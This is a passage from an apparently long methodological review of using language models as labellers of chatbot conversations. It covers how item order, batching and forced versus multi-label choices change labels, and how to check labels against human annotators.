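Dataset order can also affect closed labelling when many items share a prompt. The most dramatic results come from Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* They gave fifteen models 2,000 short items at a time and asked which of two labels was more common. The five tasks were simple, such as deciding whether a review was positive or negative, or whether "java" meant the programming language or the place. The researchers kept only items that two of the models had labelled correctly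 when given one at a time.

In each set, 1,100 items had one label and 900 had the other. The researchers arranged the same items in seven ways, for example with all the majority-label items at the start, in the middle or at the end. The table shows seven of the models. The gap is the difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst arrangements, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy over all arrangements | Gap | No valid answer |
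|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 40.0 | 1.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2% | 46.7 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.2% | 50.0 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.8% | 64.0 | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1% | 70.0 | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0% | 90.0 | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.0% | 91.1 | 28.1% |

The smallest gap among the fifteen models was 40 points. MiniMax M2.7 had a gap of 100, but it gave a valid answer in only about 5% of runs. Taking the best and worst of seven arrangements exaggerates the gaps a little, since some differences would appear by chance. But the pattern was consistent. Models generally did best when the majority came first, and more than half of those the researchers plotted did worst when the majority was in the middle.

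The models seem not to have gone through all the items. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning texts that had led to wrong answers, and 72% of them mainly discussed consecutive items from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200. If the minority items come first, a model that stops there hasn't reached any majority items. Written reasoning may not reflect everything a model does, but this explanation fits the effect of the arrangements well. Errors on individual items can't explain these results, because a labeller that got each item right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pick the wrong majority about once in a billion attempts.

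The researchers tried three alternative prompts on three models. One stressed that every item counts, one suggested counting in groups and adding up the totals, and one had the model write its own instructions first. None consistently improved accuracy, and large gaps remained with all three. The effect was smaller but still visible with 100 items.

These figures are for a single answer about a whole dataset, such as the one a manager gets after pasting in 2,000 conversations and asking what most users want. They are not flip rates for individual labels. The order of an exported file is often far from random, because software may sort it by date, customer or product, which groups similar requests together. Having a model label every conversation and ordinary software count the labels avoids the problem of the model skipping some conversations.

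### Labelling items in batches

Researchers who want a label for every item can still put many items in one prompt, usually with little effect on accuracy. Pipal and colleagues varied the number of tweets per prompt from 1 to 1,000. With up to 100 tweets, six of their eight models stayed within two percentage points of their single-tweet accuracy. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost between 27 and 36 points with 250 or more, partly because many of their answers were in an unusable format. Several models labeled the tweets' topics more accurately in larger batches. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the other tweets may help a model tell topics apart.

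That explanation implies that a tweet's label depends on its neighbours. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the dataset once and kept that order throughout, so their results can't show how many labels would change with different neighbours.

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether labels change when the same items are shuffled into different batches. Five open models with four to nine billion parameters labelled 2,000 items for each of three tasks: rating the harm in social media comments, grading students' short answers, and giving reviews one to five stars. The researchers divided the items at random into batches of 25, repeated this with new random batches, and counted how many yes-or-no decisions changed, such as whether a student's answer was correct.

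| Task | Changed with new batches | Changed with renamed item keys or reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in comments | 13.0–16.2% | 4.4–6.5% |
| Short-answer grading | 10.7–21.7% | 4.2–8.4% |
| Star ratings | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% |

The last column gives the largest change that each model showed without new batches, so the neighbours and their order account for much of the change in the first column. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed between 6% and 15% of their decisions on harm and grading. In one example, Qwen3-4B graded a student's answer as correct when it was alone, as partly correct in two batches, and as correct in a third. It gave the chosen grade a probability of at least 0.85 each time, so the probabilities did not show that the grade was unstable.

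As in earlier tests of rewording and option order, accuracy gave little sign of these changes. The models' AUROC against human labels, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, differed by at most 0.033 between batches and single items. Xie and Alanwar explain this with a model in which each item has an underlying score and the decision depends on whether the score passes a threshold. If a change of batch accounts for a share $D$ of the variation in the scores, and the threshold is at the median, the expected flip rate is

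$$F = \frac{\arccos(1 - D)}{\pi}$$

When $D$ is 1%, 4.5% of decisions flip, and when $D$ is 10%, 14.4% flip. So a small influence on the scores can change many labels, mostly those of items near the threshold, while barely affecting how well the scores rank the items.

To find what caused the changes, Xie and Alanwar varied the order of an item's neighbours, the item's own place in the batch, and which neighbours appeared with it. The order of the neighbours accounted for 42% to 69% of the difference in scores between two random batchings, depending on the model and task. The item's place accounted for 9% to 32%, and the selection of neighbours for about 15% on average.

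Shuffling changes labels partly because the labels a model has already written affect its later ones, as they do when it answers several questions about one conversation. Reordering the other items in a batch changed only 4.0% of decisions about the first item, which the model labels before any others, but around 10% to 12% in the other positions tested. When the researchers edited the models' answers partway through, swapping in the earlier labels from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions about the next item. Swapping in the other batch's texts changed 9% to 26%.

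Batching can also shift the totals. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when given them one at a time and 31% when given them in batches. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested a Llama model on choosing studies for a literature review. Batching raised its F2 score, which penalises missed studies more than false alarms, from 0.37 to 0.46. But of the 101 studies that the model excluded individually and included in batches, only 29 belonged in the review, so the higher score came with 72 new errors.

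None of these experiments used categories of user intent. Xie and Alanwar found large effects on the two tasks that involve real ambiguity and small ones on star ratings, which were easy for the models. Labeling intent is probably closer to the ambiguous tasks. The size of the effect for leading commercial models is less certain, since all nine models tested were open and had at most 32 billion parameters.

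### Separate requests and their cost

Smaller batches help only somewhat. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions on harm and grading differed from those made on single items, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty. Voting also helps only partly. Xie and Alanwar labelled every batch in nine different orders and took the majority label, which meant nine times as much labelling. More than half of the flips between two batchings remained, because reordering a batch can't average out the effect of which items are in it.

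They also took each item's majority label over fifteen random batches. This majority still differed from the single-item label for 8% to 18% of items, so batching changes some labels systematically. Where the two disagreed, the batch majority matched the human label more often in four of ten combinations of model and task, so single-item labels aren't always better. The advantage of separate requests is that an item's label doesn't depend on which other items are in the dataset.

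Training can reduce the dependence on order. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026), models scored pools of search results and software kept those above a threshold. When the researchers shuffled the pools, the sets of kept results had an average overlap of 0.656 after ordinary training and 0.835 after training that rewarded consistency across orders. Like a company's own fine-tuned labeller, this is only an option for someone who can train the model.

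For everyone else, separate requests have become cheaper because providers now discount repeated text. If the instructions come first and stay the same, the provider can store its processing of them (a cache) and charge less for reusing it. With $S$ tokens of instructions, $L$ tokens per item, $k$ items per batch and a cached price that is a fraction $c$ of the normal one, each item costs $cS + L$ in a separate request and $S/k + L$ in an uncached batch. The table gives costs in normally priced input tokens for 2,000 tokens of instructions, batches of 25 and a cached price that is 10% of the normal one. It leaves out the cost of the answers and of storing the cache.

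| Method | Tweet of 50 tokens | Conversation of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate requests, no cache | 2,050 | 4,000 |
| Separate requests, cached instructions | 250 | 2,200 |
| Batches of 25 | 130 | 2,080 |

For tweets, batching costs about half as much as separate requests with a cache. For conversations, it saves only about 5%, because most of the cost comes from reading the conversations. Pipal and colleagues report large savings because they used short texts and compared batching with uncached requests. Short instructions may not qualify for the caching discount, which requires at least 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model.

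Models can also return unusable output when items are batched. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) tested ten items per prompt on political texts. Average F1 fell by at most 0.025, but Gemma 4 26B gave unusable output for 72% of the items in one task, and GPT-5.5 did so for 68% in another. On the researcher's own computer, batching made labelling only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

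A researcher who still wants to batch can test its effect without human labels by labelling a few hundred conversations in two random batchings and once in separate requests. If the two batchings disagree much more often than two runs of the same batches, the other conversations in a batch are affecting the labels. If the batchings agree with each other but not with the separate requests, batching has shifted the labels in a way that more shuffling won't reveal.

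## Asking for more than one label

Reruns, reordered options and new batches mostly change the labels of conversations that fit two categories about equally well. Letting the labeller give both labels keeps information that is lost when it must pick one. There is much less evidence on whether this also makes labels more repeatable.

### What a forced choice hides

Suppose that, for one conversation, 40% of annotators consider only label A reasonable, 20% consider only label B reasonable, and 40% consider both reasonable. If annotators must pick one label, and those who consider both reasonable split evenly, A gets 60% of the choices and B gets 40%. If annotators can instead tick every label they consider reasonable, 80% tick A and 60% tick B.

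Another model could produce the same response sets in the same proportions over many runs, but always pick B when both labels fit.

| | Only A | Only B | Both | Forced choices (A / B) | Accept each label (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% / 40% | 80% / 60% |
| Model | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% / 60% | 80% / 60% |

The model accepts each label exactly as often as the annotators do and differs from them only in how it breaks ties. A researcher who compares majority labels gets A from the annotators and B from the model, and so counts an error.

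Researchers normally validate a language model judge by combining several human ratings into one "gold" label per item, then counting how often the judge matches it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) that this procedure can favour a worse judge when more than one rating is reasonable. A preprint of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out the mathematics and experiments in detail, with eight models instead of the published version's nine.

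### The translation matrix

The preprint describes the step from response sets to forced choices with a matrix, $F$. Each column stands for a response set and each row for an option. An entry is the probability that someone with that response set picks that option. If $\theta$ lists the share of annotators with each response set, the shares of forced choices are $O = F\theta$. For the annotators above,

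$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.4 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.2 \\ 0.4 \end{bmatrix}$$

Someone who accepts only A has to pick A, so the first two columns are the same for everyone. The last column shows how people break ties. For the model, the values in that column would be 0 and 1.

To get the share of annotators who accept each label, Guerdan and colleagues replace $F$ with a matrix that has a 1 wherever an option belongs to a response set. The last column becomes 1 and 1, and the result, which they call the multi-label vector, is 0.8 and 0.6. Its entries add up to 1.4 because annotators who accept both labels count towards each.

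Guerdan and colleagues prove that a researcher can work backwards from forced choices to response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every permitted response set has its own option. The theorem assumes that raters make no mistakes and that each option can also be a response set by itself.

In the proof, two options give two equations for three unknown shares: only A, only B, and both. The column for "both" is always a mixture of the other two columns, so the equations can't separate the three shares. Recruiting more annotators doesn't help, because it only makes the measurements of the 60% and the 40% more precise.

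Forced choices can leave large uncertainty about which labels people accept. If 60% choose A and 40% choose B, the share who accept both could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, even if the researcher knows that those who accept both split evenly between the two. The share who accept B could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

Adding a "both A and B" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both fit, would fully specify this task. This soon becomes impractical for intent labels, because every possible set of labels needs its own option. Three labels have seven such sets, and the 24 topics in OpenAI's list have about 16.8 million. Asking annotators to tick every label that fits is much easier, because the multi-label vector needs only one number per label.

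### Four ways to aggregate the ratings

Guerdan and colleagues distinguish four ways to turn many ratings of one item into a short list of numbers. The table applies them to the example. The hard response set includes an option if it is accepted in at least half of the ratings.

| Aggregation | What it records | Annotators (A, B) | Model (A, B) | A measure that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | The most common forced choice | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Cohen's kappa |
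| Soft | The share of forced choices for each option | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | KL divergence |
| Hard response set | Every option that enough ratings accept | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Coverage |
| Soft response set | The share of ratings that accept each option | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6 | Mean squared error |

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Coverage is how often the judge's answer falls within the human response set. Mean squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the two rows of numbers, averaged over items.

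Soft aggregation looks like a good compromise, since it keeps a record of how much people disagreed. The trouble is that it still uses forced choices. The preprint gives an example with two judges, Z and W:

| | Only A | Only B | Both | Ties go to | Forced choices (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | B | 40% / 60% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | A | 40% / 60% |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | A | 50% / 50% |

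KL divergence ranks judge Z above judge W because Z matches the human forced choices perfectly. But W's response sets are identical to the human ones, while Z accepts B every time and only 60% of people do. The preprint mistakenly gives Z's acceptance of B as 0.6, although the response sets it reports for Z add up to 1.0. Correcting this raises Z's squared error from the printed 0.01 to 0.17, which makes the example stronger.

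### The test on 11 rating tasks

Guerdan and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice on 11 rating tasks from existing datasets. One task covered toxic comments, three covered the logical relation between short texts, and five covered the quality of summaries, such as their fluency and factual accuracy. The last two covered whether a chatbot's reply was understandable and whether it used a given fact.

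The preprint describes the procedure:

1. Each model rated every sampled item ten times at temperature 1.0, both with a forced-choice prompt and with a prompt to select all options that could reasonably apply.
2. The human ratings were all forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate human response sets. They used a parameter, $\beta$, for the chance that someone who chose the negative option (such as "not toxic") would also have accepted the positive one. They repeated the analysis with a range of values for $\beta$.
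3. For each agreement measure, they chose the judge with the best score and checked how well it did two practical jobs. In content filtering, the judge should block the same outputs as people would. In prevalence estimation, it should find the same share of outputs with a given property.

Prevalence estimation is also what a company does when it publishes the share of conversations with a given intent.

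The models broke ties very differently. For summary fluency, estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. In the published results, standard validation with forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets.

That figure is a maximum, and the abstract doesn't give its units. The preprint describes the largest error in a fluency example as 28%, meaning an extra error of 0.28 in the estimated share of fluent summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. In that example, one version of KL divergence favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate. On one of the tasks about logical relations, however, Cohen's kappa picked the best judge for estimating prevalence.

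The preprint also includes a simulation of 50 judges, which isolates the cause. Forced-choice measures did about as well as the others when people and judges tended to break ties the same way, but did badly when they tended to break them in opposite ways. Ambiguous items alone therefore don't make a comparison unreliable. Random mistakes by the human raters affected the ranking of judges less, because they lowered every judge's score similarly.

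The 31% calls for caution because nobody asked the human raters for their response sets, and the simulated sets depend on strong assumptions. The assumptions in the preprint include that a rater who chose "toxic" would never also have accepted "not toxic", and that $\beta$ is the same for every item in a task.

The comparison also favors response sets. Both practical tasks define the right answer as whatever enough people would accept, so a measure based on acceptance should predict success well. The advantage could be smaller for a company that needs one label per conversation, perhaps to send each customer to one department. The broader point about tie-breaking doesn't depend on the size of the effect or on the models, most of which were released in 2023 and 2024.

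### Applying the recommendations to intents

Guerdan and colleagues make four recommendations:

1. **Specify the task fully where possible.** In the simulation, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful as three on an underspecified one.
2. **Otherwise, collect response sets.** Compare people with the judge using a continuous measure, such as mean squared error.
3. **If forced choices already exist, collect both kinds of rating for a small sample.** The researcher can use the sample to estimate how people break ties and then correct the rest. This worked almost as well as knowing the true translation matrix. The preprint gives the size of the sample as 100 paired ratings in one place and 200 in another.
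4. **If only forced choices are available, compare their distributions instead of the majority labels.** The preprint recommends KL divergence from the human distribution to the judge's, but a caption in its appendix reports that the reverse direction worked better. A researcher who relies on this measure should probably compute both.

Researchers who label intents often use a simpler remedy, a tie-break rule. For example, the prompt might include "if the user asks for a document, choose 'write text'". The rule gives people and models the same last column in the translation matrix, so they stop disagreeing about ties, but it does not recover the response sets. The slow-script conversation would be labeled "write text" every time, and the user's question about the code would not be counted.

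Some conversations also fit two labels equally well because the list of labels mixes two questions. "Fix code" names both a subject and an action, while "write text" names only an action. Asking about the subject and the action separately would leave fewer conversations with two reasonable answers, although the slow-script conversation would still have two because the user asked for both an explanation and an email.

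### Do several labels stabilise the results?

Soroka and colleagues say that allowing several labels can stabilise results, and they cite Guerdan and colleagues, who didn't test this. Guerdan and colleagues studied which judge a researcher should choose, and they used the ten repeated answers per item to estimate each model's probabilities rather than to check whether one run matches the next. Soroka and colleagues' own baseline allowed several labels and was still unstable, but GPT-4.1 also had to invent the categories, so the baseline isn't a fair test of the claim either.

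The claim is plausible for some conversations. If two labels fit equally well, a labeller that must choose one picks at random, while a labeller that can give both could do so every time. But a labeller that can give several labels has to decide whether each one applies, and any of those decisions can change between runs. The table shows three invented conversations, assuming that the labeller decides on each label independently.

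| Conversation | Chance that a forced choice is A | Two forced choices match | Chance of including A, B | Two label sets match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels clearly fit | 0.5 | 50% | 0.95, 0.95 | 82% |
| Both labels are doubtful | 0.5 | 50% | 0.7, 0.7 | 34% |
| A clearly fits, B is doubtful | 0.9 | 82% | 0.99, 0.3 | 57% |

Asking for several labels helps in the first case and hurts in the other two. In the third, the labeller is almost certain to choose A, but allowing an optional second label makes the full answer much less repeatable. Long lists of labels also give two runs more chances to differ. If the runs agree on each of 24 yes-or-no decisions 98% of the time, they will return identical sets for only about 62% of conversations.

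The most useful real data comes from *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, the 2025 study of unhelpful patterns of thinking. GPT-4 and GPT-4o labelled 2,530 messages from people seeking a therapist's advice, choosing from ten distortions and "no distortion". One prompt allowed any number of labels, while the other asked for the dominant distortion and, if applicable, a second one. The models labelled every message five times with each prompt, at two temperatures.

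Most messages kept at least one label. With GPT-4 at temperature 0.5, more than 90% had a label that appeared in all five runs. In every set-up, at least 84% had one that appeared in four or more. Fleiss' kappa was less flattering:

| Model and temperature | One main label, optional second | Any number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4, 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
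| GPT-4o, 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The researchers calculated kappa for each label separately, as present or absent, and averaged the results. An inconsistent label therefore lowers the average even if another label on the same message never changes. Rare distortions count as much as common ones.

Removing the two-label limit had almost no effect, while the model and the temperature had a large effect. The study never required exactly one label, so it can't show whether going from one label to two makes labels more or less stable. Testing this would be easy, since it only requires collecting repeated labels with one-label and two-label prompts.

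The researchers kept only labels that appeared in at least four of the five runs. This is a reasonable way to separate a stable main label from unstable extras, but some messages had no label that met the threshold. Removing every message that was ambiguous under either prompt lost 6% of the data for GPT-4 at temperature 0.5 and 25% for GPT-4o at 0.7. In a study of user intents, dropping those conversations would change the sample, because conversations without a stable label are unlikely to be typical.

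### Measuring the overlap between label sets

Exact agreement treats two sets that share most of their labels as a complete mismatch. Jaccard overlap gives partial credit. For label sets $S$ and $T$, it is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(S, T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

If one run labels the slow-script conversation "fix code" and "write text", and the next gives only "write text", the overlap is 1/2. If the next run instead gives "learn a concept" and "write text", the overlap is 1/3. When each run gives a single label, the overlap is always 0 or 1, so the average overlap equals percentage agreement.

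The cognitive-distortion study prints the labels for one message, from a mother whose five-year-old daughter had reported hearing voices. Five runs make ten pairs, which is enough to calculate both measures for this message:

| Set-up | Labels over five runs | Identical sets | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 0.5, optional second label | Personalization (5 runs) | 100% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, 0.5, any number | Personalization and fortune telling (3), personalization and emotional reasoning (2) | 40% | 0.60 |
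| GPT-4o, 0.5, any number | No distortion (3), personalization (2) | 40% | 0.40 |

The last two rows have the same exact agreement, but the models' answers varied in different ways. GPT-4 always found personalization (taking undue responsibility for outside events) and varied only in the second label, while GPT-4o varied on whether there was any distortion at all. One message isn't enough to tell which prompt is more stable in general. At temperature 0.7, GPT-4 gave identical sets of labels for this message more often when it could use any number of them.

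Overlap can also rise while exact agreement falls. Suppose a labeller sorts 100 conversations twice, using three equally common labels. When asked for one label, the two runs match on 60 conversations, so exact agreement is 60% and average overlap is 0.60. When asked for the two best labels, the runs give the same pair for 50 conversations and different pairs for the other 50. Any two different pairs from a list of three share exactly one label, so their overlap is 1/3. Exact agreement therefore falls to 50%, while average overlap rises to about 0.67.

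| | Identical sets | Average overlap | Overlap expected by chance | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 60% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Two labels | 50% | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Asking for two labels instead of one increases the overlap, but the labels are less repeatable after correcting for chance. Larger sets share more labels by chance, especially when the list is short. The alphas in the table correct for this and measure the disagreement between two sets as one minus their overlap.

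With 24 equally common labels, chance overlap is about 0.04 for single labels and 0.06 for pairs, so correcting for chance matters less. A labeller that gives every label to every conversation has an overlap of 1, however long the list is.

Another measure, MASI, multiplies Jaccard overlap by a factor that is larger when one set of labels contains the other, so a missing second label lowers the score less than a swapped one. Counting the items on which two runs share at least one label is very lenient, and the count tends to rise whenever the labeller gives more labels.

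Which of these to use depends on how the labels will be used. If a company publishes how often each intent occurs, agreement on each label separately is the most relevant. If it uses the main label to send conversations to different teams, only that label needs to be stable. The prompt should then ask for the main label explicitly, so that the researcher doesn't have to infer it from the order of the labels.

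### Over-labelling and totals above 100%

When a model gives a response set, it can include "learn a concept" whenever that label is reasonable, even if another label fits better and would be chosen in a forced choice. A model can find some reason to apply "learn a concept" to almost any conversation that contains an explanation, and a prompt that asks for every label that "could reasonably apply" probably encourages this.

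*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, Cisco, 2026) found that a small model over-labelled conversations. Several models judged whether conversations involved harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime. In 93% of the disagreements between GPT-5.4 Nano and the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, Nano had flagged the conversation and Opus had not. Nano tended to react to harmful keywords and ignore the exceptions in the instructions. For example, it treated fictional characters as real targets and discussions of stereotypes as hate speech.

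Some agreement measures reward over-labelling. A labeller that returns every label will always include the right one, which gives it perfect coverage. Mean squared error penalises this. In the example at the start, always accepting both labels gives an error of 0.20, against zero for the model that accepts A 80% of the time and B 60% of the time. Limiting the number of labels also helps, but a limit of two would again force a choice in the slow-script conversation, where three labels are reasonable.

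Published shares also become harder to read. If a company's conversations divide the same way as the annotators in the first example, A occurs in 80% of them and B in 60%. These add up to 140%, which readers used to pie charts may take for an error. The company might rescale the numbers to add up to 100%, but the resulting 57% and 43% are shares of all the labels, not of conversations.

A researcher who needs the shares to add up to 100% can instead give each conversation one vote and divide it equally among its labels. A then gets 60% and B gets 40%, the same shares a forced choice would give if the model split ties evenly. Unlike a forced choice, this method doesn't depend on how the model breaks ties.

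Comparisons over time are also less reliable when the shares total more than 100%. If a new model gives an average of 1.6 labels per conversation and the old one gave 1.4, most of the shares could rise without any change in what users want. Publishing the average number of labels with the shares would let readers notice this.

### When annotators pick only one label

People don't always use several labels even when the task allows it. Berlin and Swanda had human annotators and three large models label 392 items from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, using the same long definitions, which they call constitutions. Each constitution gives the required elements, decision rules, exceptions and worked examples for one category, and the one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. The table shows how often three labellers were not unanimous on whether there was an attempt to cause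 or obtain harm.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Berlin and Swanda then examined all 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority disagreed. They found that annotators often acted as if each conversation could have only one label. For example, an annotator might label a conversation "financial harm" but not non-violent crime, even though it met both definitions. Annotators also flagged things that only sounded harmful, such as death threats with no identifiable target.

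The models couldn't make the first mistake in the same way, because they judged each category separately. The gap for non-violent crime may therefore reflect the format of the task as much as the difference between people and models. Asking people a separate yes-or-no question about each category would be a fairer comparison, but it takes longer. Guerdan and colleagues expect response sets to require less effort from raters when there are only two or three options, because raters no longer have to choose between tied options. They expect response sets to require more effort when the list is long.

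Annotators who stop after one intent label can make a good model look bad. If they tick only "write text" and the model also returns "learn a concept", the extra label counts as a false positive, even if the annotators would have accepted it when asked. A missing tick can mean that the annotator rejected the label or never considered it, and only a separate question about that label can show which.

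Detailed definitions also made the models agree more often. Berlin and Swanda compared the models on real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, first giving them a paragraph defining each category and then the full constitution. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on whether a user intended harassment in 24.1 of every 1,000 conversations with the paragraph and 1.0 with the constitution. The largest improvement was 57-fold, for GPT-5.4 Mini.

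These rates make the labels look more stable than they are, because harmful conversations are rare and most of the others are easy to label. The sample had as few as 16 positive cases of harassment under the constitution. The constitution's many exceptions probably also reduce the number of flags, which leaves fewer cases to disagree about. Labeling common, overlapping intents such as "fix code" and "learn a concept" would be a harder test.

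Berlin and Swanda labelled each conversation once per model and definition, so they didn't measure stability directly. They argue that labels can't vary more between runs than between models. If runs are independent, this holds for the average of the two models' rates of change between runs, but one model's rate can exceed the limit. For example, if one model flags a conversation on 40% of runs and another never flags it, the two models disagree 40% of the time, but two runs of the first disagree 48% of the time. For GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, the average would be at most about one changed harassment label per 1,000 conversations, so separate yes-or-no labels can be very stable when the definition is detailed and most cases are clear.

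## Checking labels against human annotation

Researchers can measure stability without human labels, but a stable labeller can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100 three times each, and nine people scored the same answers. LLaMA gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But the correlation with the people's average score was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen.

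LLaMA's scores were more repeatable than Qwen's but less accurate. They were 23 points higher than people's on average, compared with 9.5 points for Qwen. The two models' scores matched each other better than they matched people's (a correlation of 0.531), so checking the models only against each other would have made them look more accurate than they were. Human disagreement can't explain the gap, because the nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967, which is unusually high for ratings of open-ended answers. Both judges are small and old, and the answers came from GPT-2, an even older model, so the gap for current models could be quite different in size.

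### The codebook and the sample

A human check begins with a codebook, which defines each category and explains what to do when more than one fits. In Baumann and colleagues' study of developers' prompts to coding agents, two annotators revised the definitions until they agreed on the labels for ten prompts. They then labelled another 90 prompts separately, and the agreement figure comes from those labels. Afterwards they discussed their disagreements and settled on one "gold" label per prompt, so agreement measured at that point would have been 100%.

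Comparing human labels with the model's can also improve a codebook. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Over several rounds, the team cut its list of codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", from 53 to 28 and rewrote definitions where people and the model disagreed. Definitions revised this way will fit the messages that prompted the revisions, so the final check needs new messages.

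In an appendix to a 2025 study of Claude conversations, Anthropic describes revising its definitions and prompts until people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of labels. A team that keeps revising and measuring on the same conversations will reach such a target more easily than it would on new ones. The target is also very low for a rare category, because a labeller that never uses the category would still agree with people on almost every conversation.

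The sample should come from the data whose labels the researcher will publish. Researchers who have promised not to read private conversations can't do this, so they often use WildChat, whose users agreed to share their chats. Anthropic used it, as did Chatterji and colleagues in the OpenAI study, with a sample of 149 conversations, according to a review on the blog Thoughtful Technologist.

However, WildChat is an unusual sample of chatbot use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares it with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and finds that WildChat has unusually many heavy users. Late in the study period, in 2024, generating text made up 55.3% of tasks in WildChat and 11.6% in Copilot. Looking up information made up 16.6% of tasks in WildChat and 49.2% in Copilot.

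A difference like this can change a labeller's overall accuracy even if its accuracy on each type of request stays the same. Suppose it labels 90% of writing requests and 60% of lookups correctly. Its overall accuracy is 82.5% if there are three writing requests for every lookup, but 66% if there are four lookups for every writing request.

A simple random sample is the easiest to interpret, because its agreement rate estimates the rate for the whole dataset. But 300 random conversations will include only about three from a category that makes up 1% of the dataset. A stratified sample solves this by taking a set number of conversations from each group, usually grouped by the model's labels.

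Moore and colleagues read all 81 messages that their model had labelled as suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. They confirmed 82 of the 133 labelled as violent thoughts. This removed the false alarms for two very sensitive codes, but some suicidal messages may remain among the unflagged ones, because reading only what the model flagged does not reveal what it missed.

Missed cases of a rare category are hard to rule out. If people read 300 unflagged conversations and find no missed cases, the rate could still be as high as about 1% (three divided by the sample size gives an approximate 95% upper limit). OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning. For a category that rare, the 1% limit is nearly seven times the size of the whole category.

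### Measuring the human ceiling

At least two people should label the sample separately, without seeing the model's labels. Someone who sees "fix code" next to the slow-script conversation may accept that label, even if they would have chosen "write text" on their own. The agreement between people is called the human ceiling, because we can't usually expect a model to agree with people much more than they agree with each other.

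Four studies from 2026 report both kinds of agreement for real conversations. Baumann and colleagues labelled developers' intents with Qwen3.5-27B. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) labelled the topics of requests for advice, first in seven broad groups and then in 25 narrow ones. Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o-mini to label whether a chatbot had completed the user's task, and Moore and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to apply their 28 codes.

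| What the labels describe | Items | Categories | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of a developer's prompt | 90 for people, 100 for the model | 7 plus "other" | Kappa 0.71 (76%) | 76% with the gold label |
| Topic of a request for advice, broad | 100 | 7 | Kappa 0.72 (76%) | Kappa 0.61 with each person (67%) |
| Topic of a request for advice, narrow | 100 | 25 | Kappa 0.70 (73%) | Kappa 0.55 and 0.57 (58% and 60%) |
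| Whether the task was completed | 300, minus skipped items | 3 | Kappa 0.25 (62%) | Kappa 0.29 and 0.12 (52% and 39%) |
| Codes in delusional chats | 560 | 28 yes-or-no codes | Fleiss' kappa 0.61 | Kappa 0.57 with the majority (78%) |

The differences between rows can't be used to rank the models, because the categories and sampling methods also differ. Within the advice study, the longer list barely changed the two people's agreement with each other but somewhat lowered the model's agreement with them.

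Older checks gave similar results. Hicke and Tomlinson report that in Microsoft's *TnT-LLM* (2024), GPT-4 and a human consensus had a kappa of 0.57 on user intents and 0.70 on subject areas. They based their own intent and subject prompts closely on that work but ran them on GPT-4o-mini, so these figures are only indirect evidence for their labels. In the OpenAI study, kappa between people was 0.46 for the topic of a conversation and 0.13 for the quality of the interaction. A kappa of 0.13 is barely above chance, so the human labels for quality are almost useless for checking a model.

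### Comparing the model with people

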